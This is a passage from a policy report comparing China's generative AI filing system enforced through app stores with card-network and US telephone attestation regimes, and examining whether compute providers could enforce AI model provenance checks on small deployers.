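Apple began removing unlicensed chatbots two weeks before the interim measures took effect. On 1 August 2023, it removed more than a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store, as Shen reported in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. One was OpenCat, a small deployer's app that Apple removed because of the model behind it. According to Gizmodo, Apple told the developer that ChatGPT, which OpenCat used, lacked the permits required in China.

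TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) reports that the removals also affected SparkDesk, a chatbot by the Chinese company iFlytek. A source close to the regulators blamed the way such apps collected and used data. iFlytek could hardly have shown Apple a filing for SparkDesk, since the CAC approved the first models only at the end of that month.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), which governs AI-generated and AI-altered media, already applied to app stores by then. It took effect in January 2023 and requires stores to check the safety assessments and filings of apps that make such media, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

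Since 1 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC's) *Notice on Issuing the Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content* (2025) has also required app stores to ask each developer, before listing an app, whether the app generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's documents on labelling. AI content needs a label that users can see or hear, and its file must contain hidden data that includes the name or code of the service that made it. In November 2025 the CAC enforced these rules by issuing warnings, ordering corrections and having apps removed from stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*.

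Some app stores have probably checked filings less carefully than others. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), Huawei added a special review of filings and labels to its app store during a campaign that year. Stores had by then been responsible for checking filings for more than three years.

App store owners have to file their own models too. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists Apple Intelligence and services from Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi among them. All five companies run app stores in China, so they decide whether to list apps that compete with their own assistants. But a Chinese store has less freedom than AWS would to favour its own product, because a rejected developer can point to a government-issued registration number.

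### Cloud companies have no matching duty

The interim measures, the 2022 rules and the labelling measures do not expressly require a cloud company to check whether a customer's model has been filed. If the tenancy firm rented a server in Shanghai, the cloud company could let it load an unfiled model without breaking any of the three.

The 2022 rules place duties on "technical supporters", meaning those who provide technical support for synthetic media services. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that these companies must file their own algorithms if the algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A cloud company that hosts a model for its customers may well be a technical supporter. The term is vague enough that someone could try to apply it to companies that only rent out machines, but the duties, such as managing training data and reviewing algorithms, suit companies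 that supply models. The filing duty also doesn't require a technical supporter to check its customers' algorithms.

Since 2005, China has required hosting companies to refuse to connect any website in mainland China that lacks an ordinary website registration, and a 2023 notice created a similar duty for apps. The tenancy firm would therefore have to show its cloud company a registration for its website, but not for its model. The government could add the model's filing number to this check with few new procedures. As of late 2026 it had not done so, though its planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on a general AI law.

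App stores are a more natural place than cloud companies to check registration numbers, because the filing duty applies to services offered to the public. A store sees a product with a name, a description and a company behind it, while a cloud company sees only a rented server, which might run a public chatbot, an internal tool that needs no filing or something unrelated to AI. The store can also refuse one app without cutting off the rest of the company's business.

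An app store's refusal is also harder to get around than a compute provider's. A firm that loses its server can rent another, but iPhone users in China normally get their apps from Apple's store, and a handful of companies run the main stores for other phones. China also blocks many foreign websites, so a firm can't count on reaching Chinese users from a server abroad. Stores can check registration numbers against lists the CAC publishes, so they don't have to judge the models themselves.

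A firm that offers its assistant only on a website avoids app stores, so officials have to find it by other means. Beijing's local office combines checks by platforms with its own patrols, technical screening and tips, and Jiangsu province has opened a channel for complaints about AI services.

### How many services have a number

The numbers grew quickly in 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* gives those for June, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives those for August. The October totals are in the CAC's November notice.

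| Date | Filed services | Registered apps and features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color cautions that the registration numbers are not counts of models or companies. Still, registrations more than doubled in ten months and sped up over the year. Local offices registered 68 apps and features in May and June, and 224 in September and October.

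Enforcement probably explains part of this. At the end of April the CAC announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Missing filings and registrations came first on its list of targets, which also included poor safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. By 6 July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products (including websites, apps and agents) and 26,000 accounts, and had taken down nine open-source datasets.

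Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* reports that all 14,000 products were removed, but the CAC's Chinese wording means only that officials dealt with them, possibly through lesser measures. The figure also combines several kinds of violation, such as missing labels and weak content filters, so it doesn't show how many services lacked a filing.

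Mondaq's guide describes a company that added a question-and-answer feature to its product by calling a filed model, and assumed that the model's filing covered the feature. The local regulator disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure. The guide calls the company's mistake a common one.

Many firms have probably built apps on filed models without registering them. A single filed model can support thousands of apps, yet in October China still had fewer registered apps than filed services. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June, so it would be surprising if the 955 registered apps and features were all that small firms had built on filed models.

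### What the number certifies

A filing number identifies a service that the CAC has accepted. Unlike a cryptographic signature, it is not tied to the model's weights. The tenancy firm could therefore register one filed model and use another, and an app store would have trouble noticing. The filed model's developer might notice, since it could see that the supposed customer was sending it no requests, but someone would first have to ask the developer.

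The tests behind the number cover political content as well as safety. The interim measures require services to respect "core socialist values". The first group of the 31 risks includes inciting people to overthrow the government, harming national unity, terrorism and obscenity. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. The questions a model may not refuse include some about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. A model could lose marks for an accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

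The 2026 campaign combined the same aims. Its second phase targeted nudify apps, which almost any government would want to stop, and what officials consider distorted AI versions of classic literature. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists "harmful values" among the faults of the low-grade content that officials wanted to remove.

Critics see the registration system as an extension of censorship. heise online's *AI content must be labeled in China from September* calls the CAC the Communist Party's censorship authority, and ABC Color places the rules within Beijing's system for controlling information online. Enforcement through app stores strengthens this objection, because a private company removes the app and the developer may learn little about what the government objected to. When Apple removed OpenCat, it told the developer about missing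 permits and didn't have to decide whether the app had harmed anyone.

The system's defenders emphasise user protection. *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025), an article in the party newspaper People's Daily, begins with a traveller who asks an AI app for suggestions and sees a new warning to check the answer. Merits & Tree argue that filings let regulators know what services exist and deal with risks early. Mondaq's guide adds, in discussing small deployers, that the regulator needs to know which apps bring a model to the public as well as who made the model. That argument doesn't depend on political control. Like a bill of materials, the registrations could help officials find every app that depends on a faulty model.

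Another government could copy the register without the political tests. App stores could ask for a number in the same way, and a firm that used a well-known model could get one without paying for its own test. But China keeps registration cheap by relying mostly on the filing of the underlying model, so a registered app may never have been tested for safety itself.

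## Card and telephone networks that require attestation

A Chinese app store can require a registration number because most apps have no other way onto a phone. Card payments and telephone calls also run through a few operators, which require statements from a very large number of small companies. A shop that accepts cards has to declare that it protects its customers' card numbers. A US phone company has to vouch for its callers, and it can lose its connection to other phone companies if it neglects its duties.

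### From the card network to the shop

Visa and Mastercard set rules that banks must accept to join their networks. Some of these banks issue cards to the public, while others, known as acquiring banks, collect card payments for shops. Acquiring banks write the relevant rules into their contracts with shops, most of which have no contract with Visa or Mastercard themselves. Small businesses often deal only with a payment processor such as Stripe, which passes on the rules from the acquiring bank.

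Suppose 400 tenants each pay the tenancy-law firm $20 a month by card. The firm accepts its processor's terms on a web page and has no direct contact with Visa. If the firm breaks a network rule, Visa can fine the acquiring bank. The bank recovers the money from the processor, which charges the firm or closes its account. The bank and the processor would bear the loss if the firm couldn't pay, so they have a reason to check on it. The November export rule similarly makes a chip supplier ask about a data center's customers.

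Mastercard also runs a shared list, called MATCH, of businesses whose accounts a bank has closed for reasons such as fraud or failure to meet the security standard. Acquiring banks must check it before taking on a new business. Entries stay on the list for five years. A bank may still accept a listed business, but many won't.

### Self-assessment and outside audits

The card companies' security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), cover how a business stores and transmits card numbers, who can see them, and how the business tests its systems. A council that the card companies founded writes the standard, but the companies enforce it themselves and decide the penalties, as the consultancy RSI Security explains.

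The standard applies to every business that takes cards, but small ones can prove their compliance much more cheaply. SecurityMetrics' *Guide to PCI Compliance Merchant Levels* and Zum Rails' *What Is My Data Security Compliance Level* set out what Visa asks for:

| Visa transactions a year | Main evidence |
| --- | --- |
| More than 6 million | Yearly report by an outside assessor, quarterly network scan, internal scan, penetration test (a staged attack), signed attestation |
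| 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| Fewer than 20,000 online, or up to 1 million for other merchants | Self-assessment questionnaire, signed attestation, quarterly network scan |

The tenancy firm takes 4,800 payments a year, so it belongs in the bottom row. It would need an outside assessor only if it had more than 500,000 subscribers paying monthly by Visa.

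On the PCI self-assessment questionnaire, a business answers yes or no to whether it meets each requirement that applies to it. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Assessing the Security of Your Cardholder Data*, a business that answers no may have to give a date by which it will fix the problem. The questionnaire has several versions for different ways of taking cards. A firm that sends its customers to the processor's payment page gets a short one because it never handles card numbers. The council's general form, *PCI DSS v4.0 SAQ D for Merchants* (2022), comes with an Attestation of Compliance, which a company officer signs.

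A careless firm could tick yes to every question. The quarterly scan provides some protection, because a council-approved vendor probes the firm's systems from outside. Mastercard can also put any merchant in its top level at its own discretion, according to the security company VikingCloud, so a small firm that seemed risky could face a full audit. And if criminals steal card numbers from a shop, banks can often find the source by looking for the one place where all the defrauded customers used their cards. A false safety statement about an AI model would rarely be so easy to trace.

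PCI DSS doesn't regulate what a shop sells, but other network rules do, and some of them also require evidence. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks that serve adult sites to certify that those sites check the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads the material, and keep records of consent. This requirement is close to a provenance check, applied to pictures instead of models.

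### Civitai loses its card processor

Civitai is a large site for sharing image models. Users upload fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, which others download or use on the site to generate pictures. They pay for the pictures with Buzz, a currency that Civitai sells. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off by Credit Card* reports that the publication had repeatedly shown people using the site to make sexual material without the consent of those depicted.

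In May 2025 Civitai banned some types of adult content and tightened its restrictions on images of real people, at the request of a payment company that it didn't name. Despite these changes, it announced on 20 May that card payments would stop on the 23rd, and the processor then withdrew a day early without warning, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). Users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Civitai had urged them to buy annual memberships before the deadline. It promised to accept cryptocurrency or bank transfers within a week, and hoped to have a new card processor by June.

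Civitai then banned all content depicting real people. It told users that specialist payment companies had made this a condition of further talks and that it had to make the change within the week, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem*. These companies had not yet agreed to serve Civitai.

In October 2025, Civitai turned Civitai Green, the version of its site without adult content, into a separate platform with card payments and its own type of Buzz, Civitai's currency (Civitai, 2025). The main site still allowed adult images, but users had to pay for them with a different type of Buzz. Civitai described ordinary payment methods as a feature of the Green site.

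The payment companies didn't have to test any models, because Civitai's catalogue was public and anyone could find a model of a particular actress by searching for her name. They also left Civitai to find and delete the forbidden models. But people who had already downloaded those models could keep using them on their own computers, and Civitai could still take money in other ways.

Moving to a competitor didn't necessarily help the site's users. Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted models and posts involving pornography or real celebrities under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art described the restrictions as temporary.

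### The charge of censorship

404 Media presented the Tensor.Art case as another sign that payment processors now have the final say over what people can easily publish online. Few people would defend fake pornography of a real actress, but Civitai's first round of changes also removed some adult content that depicted nobody real, much of it presumably legal. Unlike a court, a processor doesn't need to find that content broke a law and can refuse the business for its own reasons.

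The argument intensified in July 2025, when the game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games under pressure from payment companies. Mastercard replied on 1 August that it hadn't evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game sites. It said it allows all lawful purchases and asks merchants only for controls that keep out unlawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, disputed this, saying that payment processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game and had cited Mastercard's rule on transactions that could damage its brand. Valve had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, without success.

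Both accounts could be true. Mastercard can write a broad rule and leave banks to interpret it, and a bank that fears a fine will interpret it strictly. The store then hears about the decision from a processor that didn't write the rule, while Mastercard says it never asked for the game's removal. A small deployer would have even more trouble than Valve finding someone to appeal to.

### How a telephone company signs a call

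For decades, anyone with the right equipment could make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, which is called spoofing. To make spoofing harder, the US requires phone companies (carriers) to use STIR/SHAKEN, a system in which the caller's carrier signs each call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, explains the system in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals for tightening it.

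When the tenancy firm phones a client to remind her of a court date, the firm's carrier attaches a small record to the call, signed with a private key. The record contains the carrier's name, the firm's number and one of three letters.

- **A** means that the carrier put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified that the customer may use this number.
- **B** means that the carrier put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but hasn't verified the number. This could happen if the firm had got its number from a different company.
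- **C** means that the carrier has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad. A carrier may also use C if it can't meet the conditions for A or B.

The client's carrier checks the signature with the matching public key. It can use the letter, along with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or label it as likely spam.

A carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies to sign calls, and it needs a token to get the certificate. An industry body called the Governance Authority requires a carrier to file a revenue form with the FCC, hold a company number, and appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database before it can get a token. Certificates expire, so the carrier must keep showing that it has a valid token.

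An A rating attests to safety only in a very limited sense. The carrier vouches for the caller's right to use the number but not for what the caller will say, so it can correctly give an A to a fraudster who rents a number under his own name.

### The database that cuts off a carrier

Every US carrier must file in the Robocall Mitigation Database, certifying that it signs calls wherever its network allows and describing how it prevents illegal robocalls. Since 2026, carriers have had to recertify by 1 March each year and report any changes within ten business days, according to Kelley Drye's *Important "Robocall" Regulatory Updates* (2026). The base fine is $10,000 for a false filing and $1,000 for a late update, and a continuing violation can bring a new fine each day, according to Mondaq's *FCC Round-Up For January 2026* (2026).

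The fines matter less than the rule that carriers may accept calls only from companies in the database. If the FCC removes a company, all other carriers must stop taking its calls within two business days. *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, describes a removed company as effectively disconnected from the US phone network.

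The FCC used this power on a large scale in August 2025. Of the 2,411 companies it had warned about faulty filings, it removed 185 from the database early in the month and over 1,200 more on 25 August, and none may file again without its permission (FCC, 2025). TransNexus, which sells software that carriers use to sign calls and block robocalls, reports in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025) that the two groups made up about 13.7% of all filings in the database.

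Later removals were much smaller. The FCC removed 14 companies on 2 September 2026 because they hadn't corrected their filings (FCC, 2026). On 13 November it removed eight more for ignoring requests to help trace suspicious calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). In a traceback, each carrier must say within 24 hours which company handed it the call, so that investigators can follow the call back to its source. Removals since January 2025 totaled more than 1,400, the great majority in August 2025.

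Most of these companies lost their connection because they left a bad filing uncorrected. The FCC didn't have to prove that they had carried any illegal calls. This makes enforcement quick and cheap, but it also lets a dishonest carrier stay in the database if its filing is in order.

### Why a refusal is hard to get around

The tenancy firm can buy its phone line from any of thousands of carriers, but if its client is with Verizon, every call to her mobile has to go through Verizon. The firm's carrier must therefore be acceptable to Verizon and to every other carrier whose customers the firm wants to call. Similarly, the firm can change card processors, but a client can pay with a Visa card only through Visa's network.

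When the FCC removes a carrier from the shared database, no US company may take its calls directly, so the carrier gains nothing by looking for a more lenient company. Companies that refuse don't lose business to competitors, because their competitors must refuse too. Without the database, a carrier that Verizon had cut off could pay a less careful company to pass its calls on to Verizon. Cloud companies have no shared list like this.

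By contrast, a carrier's refusal of an ordinary customer doesn't bind other carriers. If the tenancy firm's carrier drops it for making illegal calls, the firm doesn't go into the database, which lists only carriers, and it can apply to another carrier the same afternoon. If the FCC removes the carrier itself, all of its customers lose their service, honest or not, but all of them can move to another carrier. The threat of removal is therefore very strong against carriers but much weaker against the people who make the calls.

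Card networks come closer to excluding the small user itself. A bank that finds the tenancy firm on Mastercard's list knows that another bank has already closed the firm's account. But each bank makes its own decision, and a processor that specialises in risky businesses may accept the firm for a higher fee. Civitai was looking for such a processor in May 2025.

FCC rules forbid a carrier from blocking a 911 call unless the carrier knows without a doubt that the call is unlawful.

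### False signatures and missing ones

In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given A-level attestation to 3,978 of these calls, although the caller was using a false number. Lingo's signature made the number appear verified, but Lingo had not checked it and had relied on its customer's statement that the customer was entitled to use it.

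Lingo's case wasn't unusual. In an analysis cited by the FCC, the American Bankers Association and other groups examined 12,900 calls that illegally used the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. Separate data from one company suggests that the largest carriers are more careful. They gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, compared with 57% at other carriers.

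The letters still carry some information. In August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). A call with a C was thus about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But A is also by far the most common letter. Of every 10,000 calls, 3,380 arrived with an A, 570 with a B and 800 with a C, so the expected numbers of robocalls are

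A: 3,380 × 0.016 ≈ 54
B: 570 × 0.038 ≈ 22
C: 800 × 0.078 ≈ 62

About 39% of these robocalls (54 ÷ 138) had an A, the highest level of attestation, and would get past a carrier that let through every call with an A. The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. That was lower than the 89.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), but these are the carriers whose attestations should be trusted least.

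Part of the problem is that carriers earn money from the calls they carry, whether or not the calls are legitimate. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls in its own sample. If so, the industry could easily identify the worst offenders. Consumer advocates said other carriers kept accepting calls from a company called SK Telco even after learning from repeated tracebacks that it was a source of scams.

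The Governance Authority has taken little enforcement action. It told the FCC that it had never permanently revoked a carrier's token on its own initiative, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It has revoked tokens after the FCC acted, and says that some carriers corrected their mistakes after complaints. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed a company that issues certificates.

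Many other calls arrive with no signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology. If a call passes through an older telephone switch, the signature is lost, and the receiving carrier can't tell whether there ever was one. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus says it suspects some carriers of sending calls through old equipment on purpose, so that nobody can connect the calls with the carriers that signed them.

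The share of calls that arrive signed has grown, though not steadily. TransNexus measured 38.0% in September 2025. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) reports 42.7%, and the share reached 54.8% in August 2026, the highest TransNexus has measured. These figures come from the few hundred carriers that use its software. The August shares for attestation levels A, B and C add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference from 54.8%.

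TNS (2026), another company that sells services to carriers, reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, many of which still have old equipment. The consumer group US PIRG found that only 4,853 of 11,467 registered phone companies had fully installed the system five years after the requirement began, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Robocall scams are costing consumers more in 2026, report finds* (2026). Four of the 34 largest or most significant companies hadn't installed it at all.

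### Whether unwanted calls fell

Scam and other unwanted calls fell from nearly 2.5 billion a month in 2025 to about 2.1 billion in 2026, according to US PIRG's report. Denver7's *Scammers now steal up to $4,000 per robocall* reports that US PIRG's Colorado group compares the 2026 figure with 2.8 billion a month when the rules came in, and calls the decline modest.

The fall since 2025 may be due entirely to a change in how calls are classified. US PIRG took its figures from YouMail, a call-blocking app that estimates national totals from the calls its own users receive. In May 2026, YouMail changed its classification because legitimate callers had started using techniques that it had treated as signs of spam. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) reports that unwanted calls fell by 24% that month, to 1.92 billion, while robocalls of all kinds fell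 by only 2.1%. April's figure for unwanted calls must therefore have been about 2.5 billion (1.92 ÷ 0.76), no lower than the average for 2025.

The total number of robocalls is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how YouMail sorts them, although it includes wanted calls such as appointment reminders. The total fell by 24% between April and October 2025, to just under 3.8 billion a month, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). But the decline began months before the FCC's mass removals in August. By July 2026 the monthly total had risen to 4.35 billion, about the same as a year earlier, even though more calls were arriving signed. The twelve-month total was still the lowest since September 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend* (2026).

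The timing gives little reason to think the removals were the main cause of the decline, though they may have contributed, and nobody knows how many calls there would have been without them. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) concludes that the rules have reduced some kinds of spoofing but haven't stopped scam calls, especially those that come from abroad or use numbers that several companies have resold. People who reported losing money to a phone scam in the first half of 2026 lost $3,973 on average, nearly 8% more than a year before.

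### Checking carriers instead of callers

In May 2026 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to check one another more thoroughly. Before accepting calls from another carrier, a carrier would have to collect the other's business records, real address, owners' names and identity documents, and details of any recent investigations. It would also have to ask whether anyone else had refused to serve the other carrier or stopped serving it. The Governance Authority would make similar checks before issuing a token, and would have to remove holders who misused their tokens.

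The FCC also wants to prohibit carriers from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections. The company that deals directly with the caller would have to choose the call's attestation level, so wholesalers wouldn't have to guess about customers they have never dealt with.

The FCC argues for checking carriers more strictly than callers mostly because there are far fewer carriers. The US has about 471 million retail phone connections, but only 10,872 companies had filings in the database in April 2026, and each takes calls directly from a small share of the others. A carrier can examine a few dozen business partners closely, but not millions of subscribers. A carrier that wants to stay connected also has more reason to answer questions than a small business that has never heard of the rules.

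Stricter checks would also give large carriers a new way to exclude small ones. The FCC asks whether it should hold companies liable for using the checks to harm competitors, and whether it should judge refusals by an objective reasonableness standard. It proposes letting carriers appeal to it when they are denied a token. Carriers can already appeal when the Governance Authority revokes a token, but by May 2026 none had done so.

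## How compute supply differs from fixed, shared infrastructure

Unlike a phone company, a deployer doesn't have to connect to its competitors' networks. The tenancy-law firm can run its assistant on any machine with an internet connection and enough memory for the model. Its clients can't tell whether that machine is in Virginia, Oslo or the firm's own office. If a cloud company turns the firm away, the firm can run the assistant elsewhere and keep its clients.

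| | Telephone network | Card network | Rented compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need to connect | Carriers must reach one another's subscribers | Shops must accept the cards people carry | Only ordinary internet access |
| Substitutes | Many carriers, one shared network | Many processors, few card networks | Hundreds of separate hosts |
| Time and cost to switch | Low for a caller, but a removed carrier has nowhere to go | Low at first, much higher once a bank has closed the account | Hours or days for one machine, months for a large cluster |
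| Owning the equipment | Useless without the other subscribers | Useless without the cardholders | Practical for a small deployer |
| What the operator sees | The numbers and length of each call | The shop and amount of each payment | Hours, power and traffic, but not the model |
| Location | Foreign calls enter through a domestic carrier | The network's rules follow the card abroad | Any country with chips and a good connection |

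Distance hardly matters to the firm's users. Moving the server 6,000 kilometres away adds about 60 milliseconds to the round trip, by the rule of thumb for fibre, while the answer takes seconds to generate. The firm depends on shared networks for other things, since its clients pay by card and might want an app. But its cloud company doesn't control those networks and can't use them to enforce a refusal to serve the firm.

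### How much of the market a few companies hold

AWS had 26% of the world cloud infrastructure market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft Azure had 19% and Google Cloud had 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined 61% is slightly less than the 63% that Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) gives for the first quarter. These figures also cover ordinary websites, databases and storage, and AI services make up only about a third of the market.

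Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This share overstates how much they could withhold from small deployers. Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud division, and the others use some of their chips for their own models and products. But Microsoft also sublets capacity from neoclouds to its customers, so any condition it set would cover some chips it doesn't own.

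Neoclouds had 5% of the whole cloud market in early 2026 and a much larger share of its AI business. If nearly all of their revenue comes from AI, and AI is a third of the market, they have roughly 15% of AI cloud services. The research firm Gartner expects that share to reach 20% by 2030, according to *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026).

A provenance requirement would depend on the share of small AI deployers that rent from the companies imposing it, which none of these figures measures. A few large customers account for much of the revenue and many of the chips. Small firms may be more concentrated in the big clouds, because they already host their websites there, or less concentrated, because neoclouds are often cheaper.

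### Other places to rent

The number of companies renting out AI chips rose from 124 in October 2024 to 209 in November 2025, according to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which tests them. The commercial directory viabandwidth (2026) listed 588 in July 2026 but had confirmed only 157 as direct operators. Some of the others may be resellers that use a larger company's machines and would have to pass its conditions on to their customers.

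Neoclouds are also growing quickly. Their revenue more than tripled in a year, reaching $9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) reports that nine of them were among the world's 40 largest cloud companies by mid-2026.

A deployer can also rent chips that no cloud company owns. *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (Wiesbach and Vickery, 2026) describes Salad, a marketplace that rents out idle consumer graphics cards. A seven-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, so it fits on many gaming cards. A careful law firm would refuse to put its clients' questions on strangers' computers, but someone running a nudify service might not mind using them.

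Wiesbach and Vickery also mention TensorWave, a cloud that uses only chips from AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia. Chips designed outside the US are a smaller alternative for now. The main ones are Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI assumes Huawei sells most of them in mainland China. But a deployer anywhere could try to rent them over the internet from a Chinese cloud.

The best map of where public clouds offer AI chips is three years old. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, recorded every data-center region of six large American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023. They found regions in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. The choice narrowed quickly for anyone who wanted newer hardware:

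| Nvidia chip | Year of launch | Countries where at least one of the six offered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of those counted | 2017 or later | 30 |
| A100 | 2020 | 17 |
| H100 | 2023 | 2 |

The census left out neoclouds and Google's own chips, and H100s have spread widely since. viabandwidth lists capacity in 48 countries. The pattern is still useful because a company training a large model wants the newest chips, while a small deployer can manage with old ones. At these six companies in 2023, two governments could have controlled all access to H100s, but controlling access to all usable chips would have taken 30 governments.

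### Buying the machine instead

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card for workstations, has 96 gigabytes of memory. A model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on one card with room left for users' conversations. The card costs $16,000 on Nvidia's US site, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The firm would also have to buy the rest of the workstation and pay for electricity and repairs.

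Renting one H100 cost about $2.74 an hour in mid-October, by an index of actual transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate the price of the card would pay for

16,000 ÷ 2.74 ≈ 5,840 hours

or about eight months of continuous rental. The two chips don't perform equally, but a firm that expects to run its assistant for two or three years could reasonably buy the card even if nobody had refused it anything. The firm would then have no compute provider at all, and nobody to ask it for a safety test.

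The largest open-weight models need more memory. Kimi K2.5, which takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, would need six of these cards, which would cost $96,000 in total, not counting other expenses. A hobbyist can't easily pay that, but many small companies could.

A private machine's capabilities depend on the quality of open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 trail closed models by only about four months. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through compute partly obsolete, because their users don't depend on a few cloud providers.

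One trend, however, increases the computing that deployers need. They can get better results by having a model generate many attempts and keeping the best, or by letting it reason for longer. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. The model then needs less computing for training but more for every answer. If the tenancy firm wanted 100 attempts at each question, it would need about 100 times as much computing to serve the same clients, and a workstation would no longer be enough.

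### What keeps customers where they are

Developers can leave a compute provider only if they can get chips elsewhere, and chips were scarce in 2026. The price of the RTX PRO 6000 has nearly doubled from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. The New Indian Express attributes the increase to demand and a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027. Large technology companies can secure supplies years ahead, while small cloud companies and start-ups may have to pay more.

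Rental prices also rose between January and October, by 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, according to data from the trading platform Ornn in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Prices move quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September. It appears to have fallen again after that, based on the later transaction index.

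The neoclouds that look like alternatives have sold much of their capacity in advance. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, both neoclouds, during 2026. Measured AI's newsletter article *Neoclouds* describes multi-year contracts, the largest for about 100,000 chips. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI labs still don't use most of the world's AI compute, but thinks they could take a much larger share within a few years. A small deployer would then have to find capacity among what the labs left over.

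Synergy's chief analyst says that electricity and local protests constrain new data centers, but still expects US capacity to double in three years, with more than 700 sites planned (Haranas, 2026, *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns*).

A compute shortage strengthens a cloud company's bargaining position in two ways. A refused customer has trouble finding another host, and the cloud company can rent the empty machine to the next customer in the queue. With a long enough queue, the loss of profit from checking in the earlier example would almost disappear, and checking would cost little more than the paperwork.

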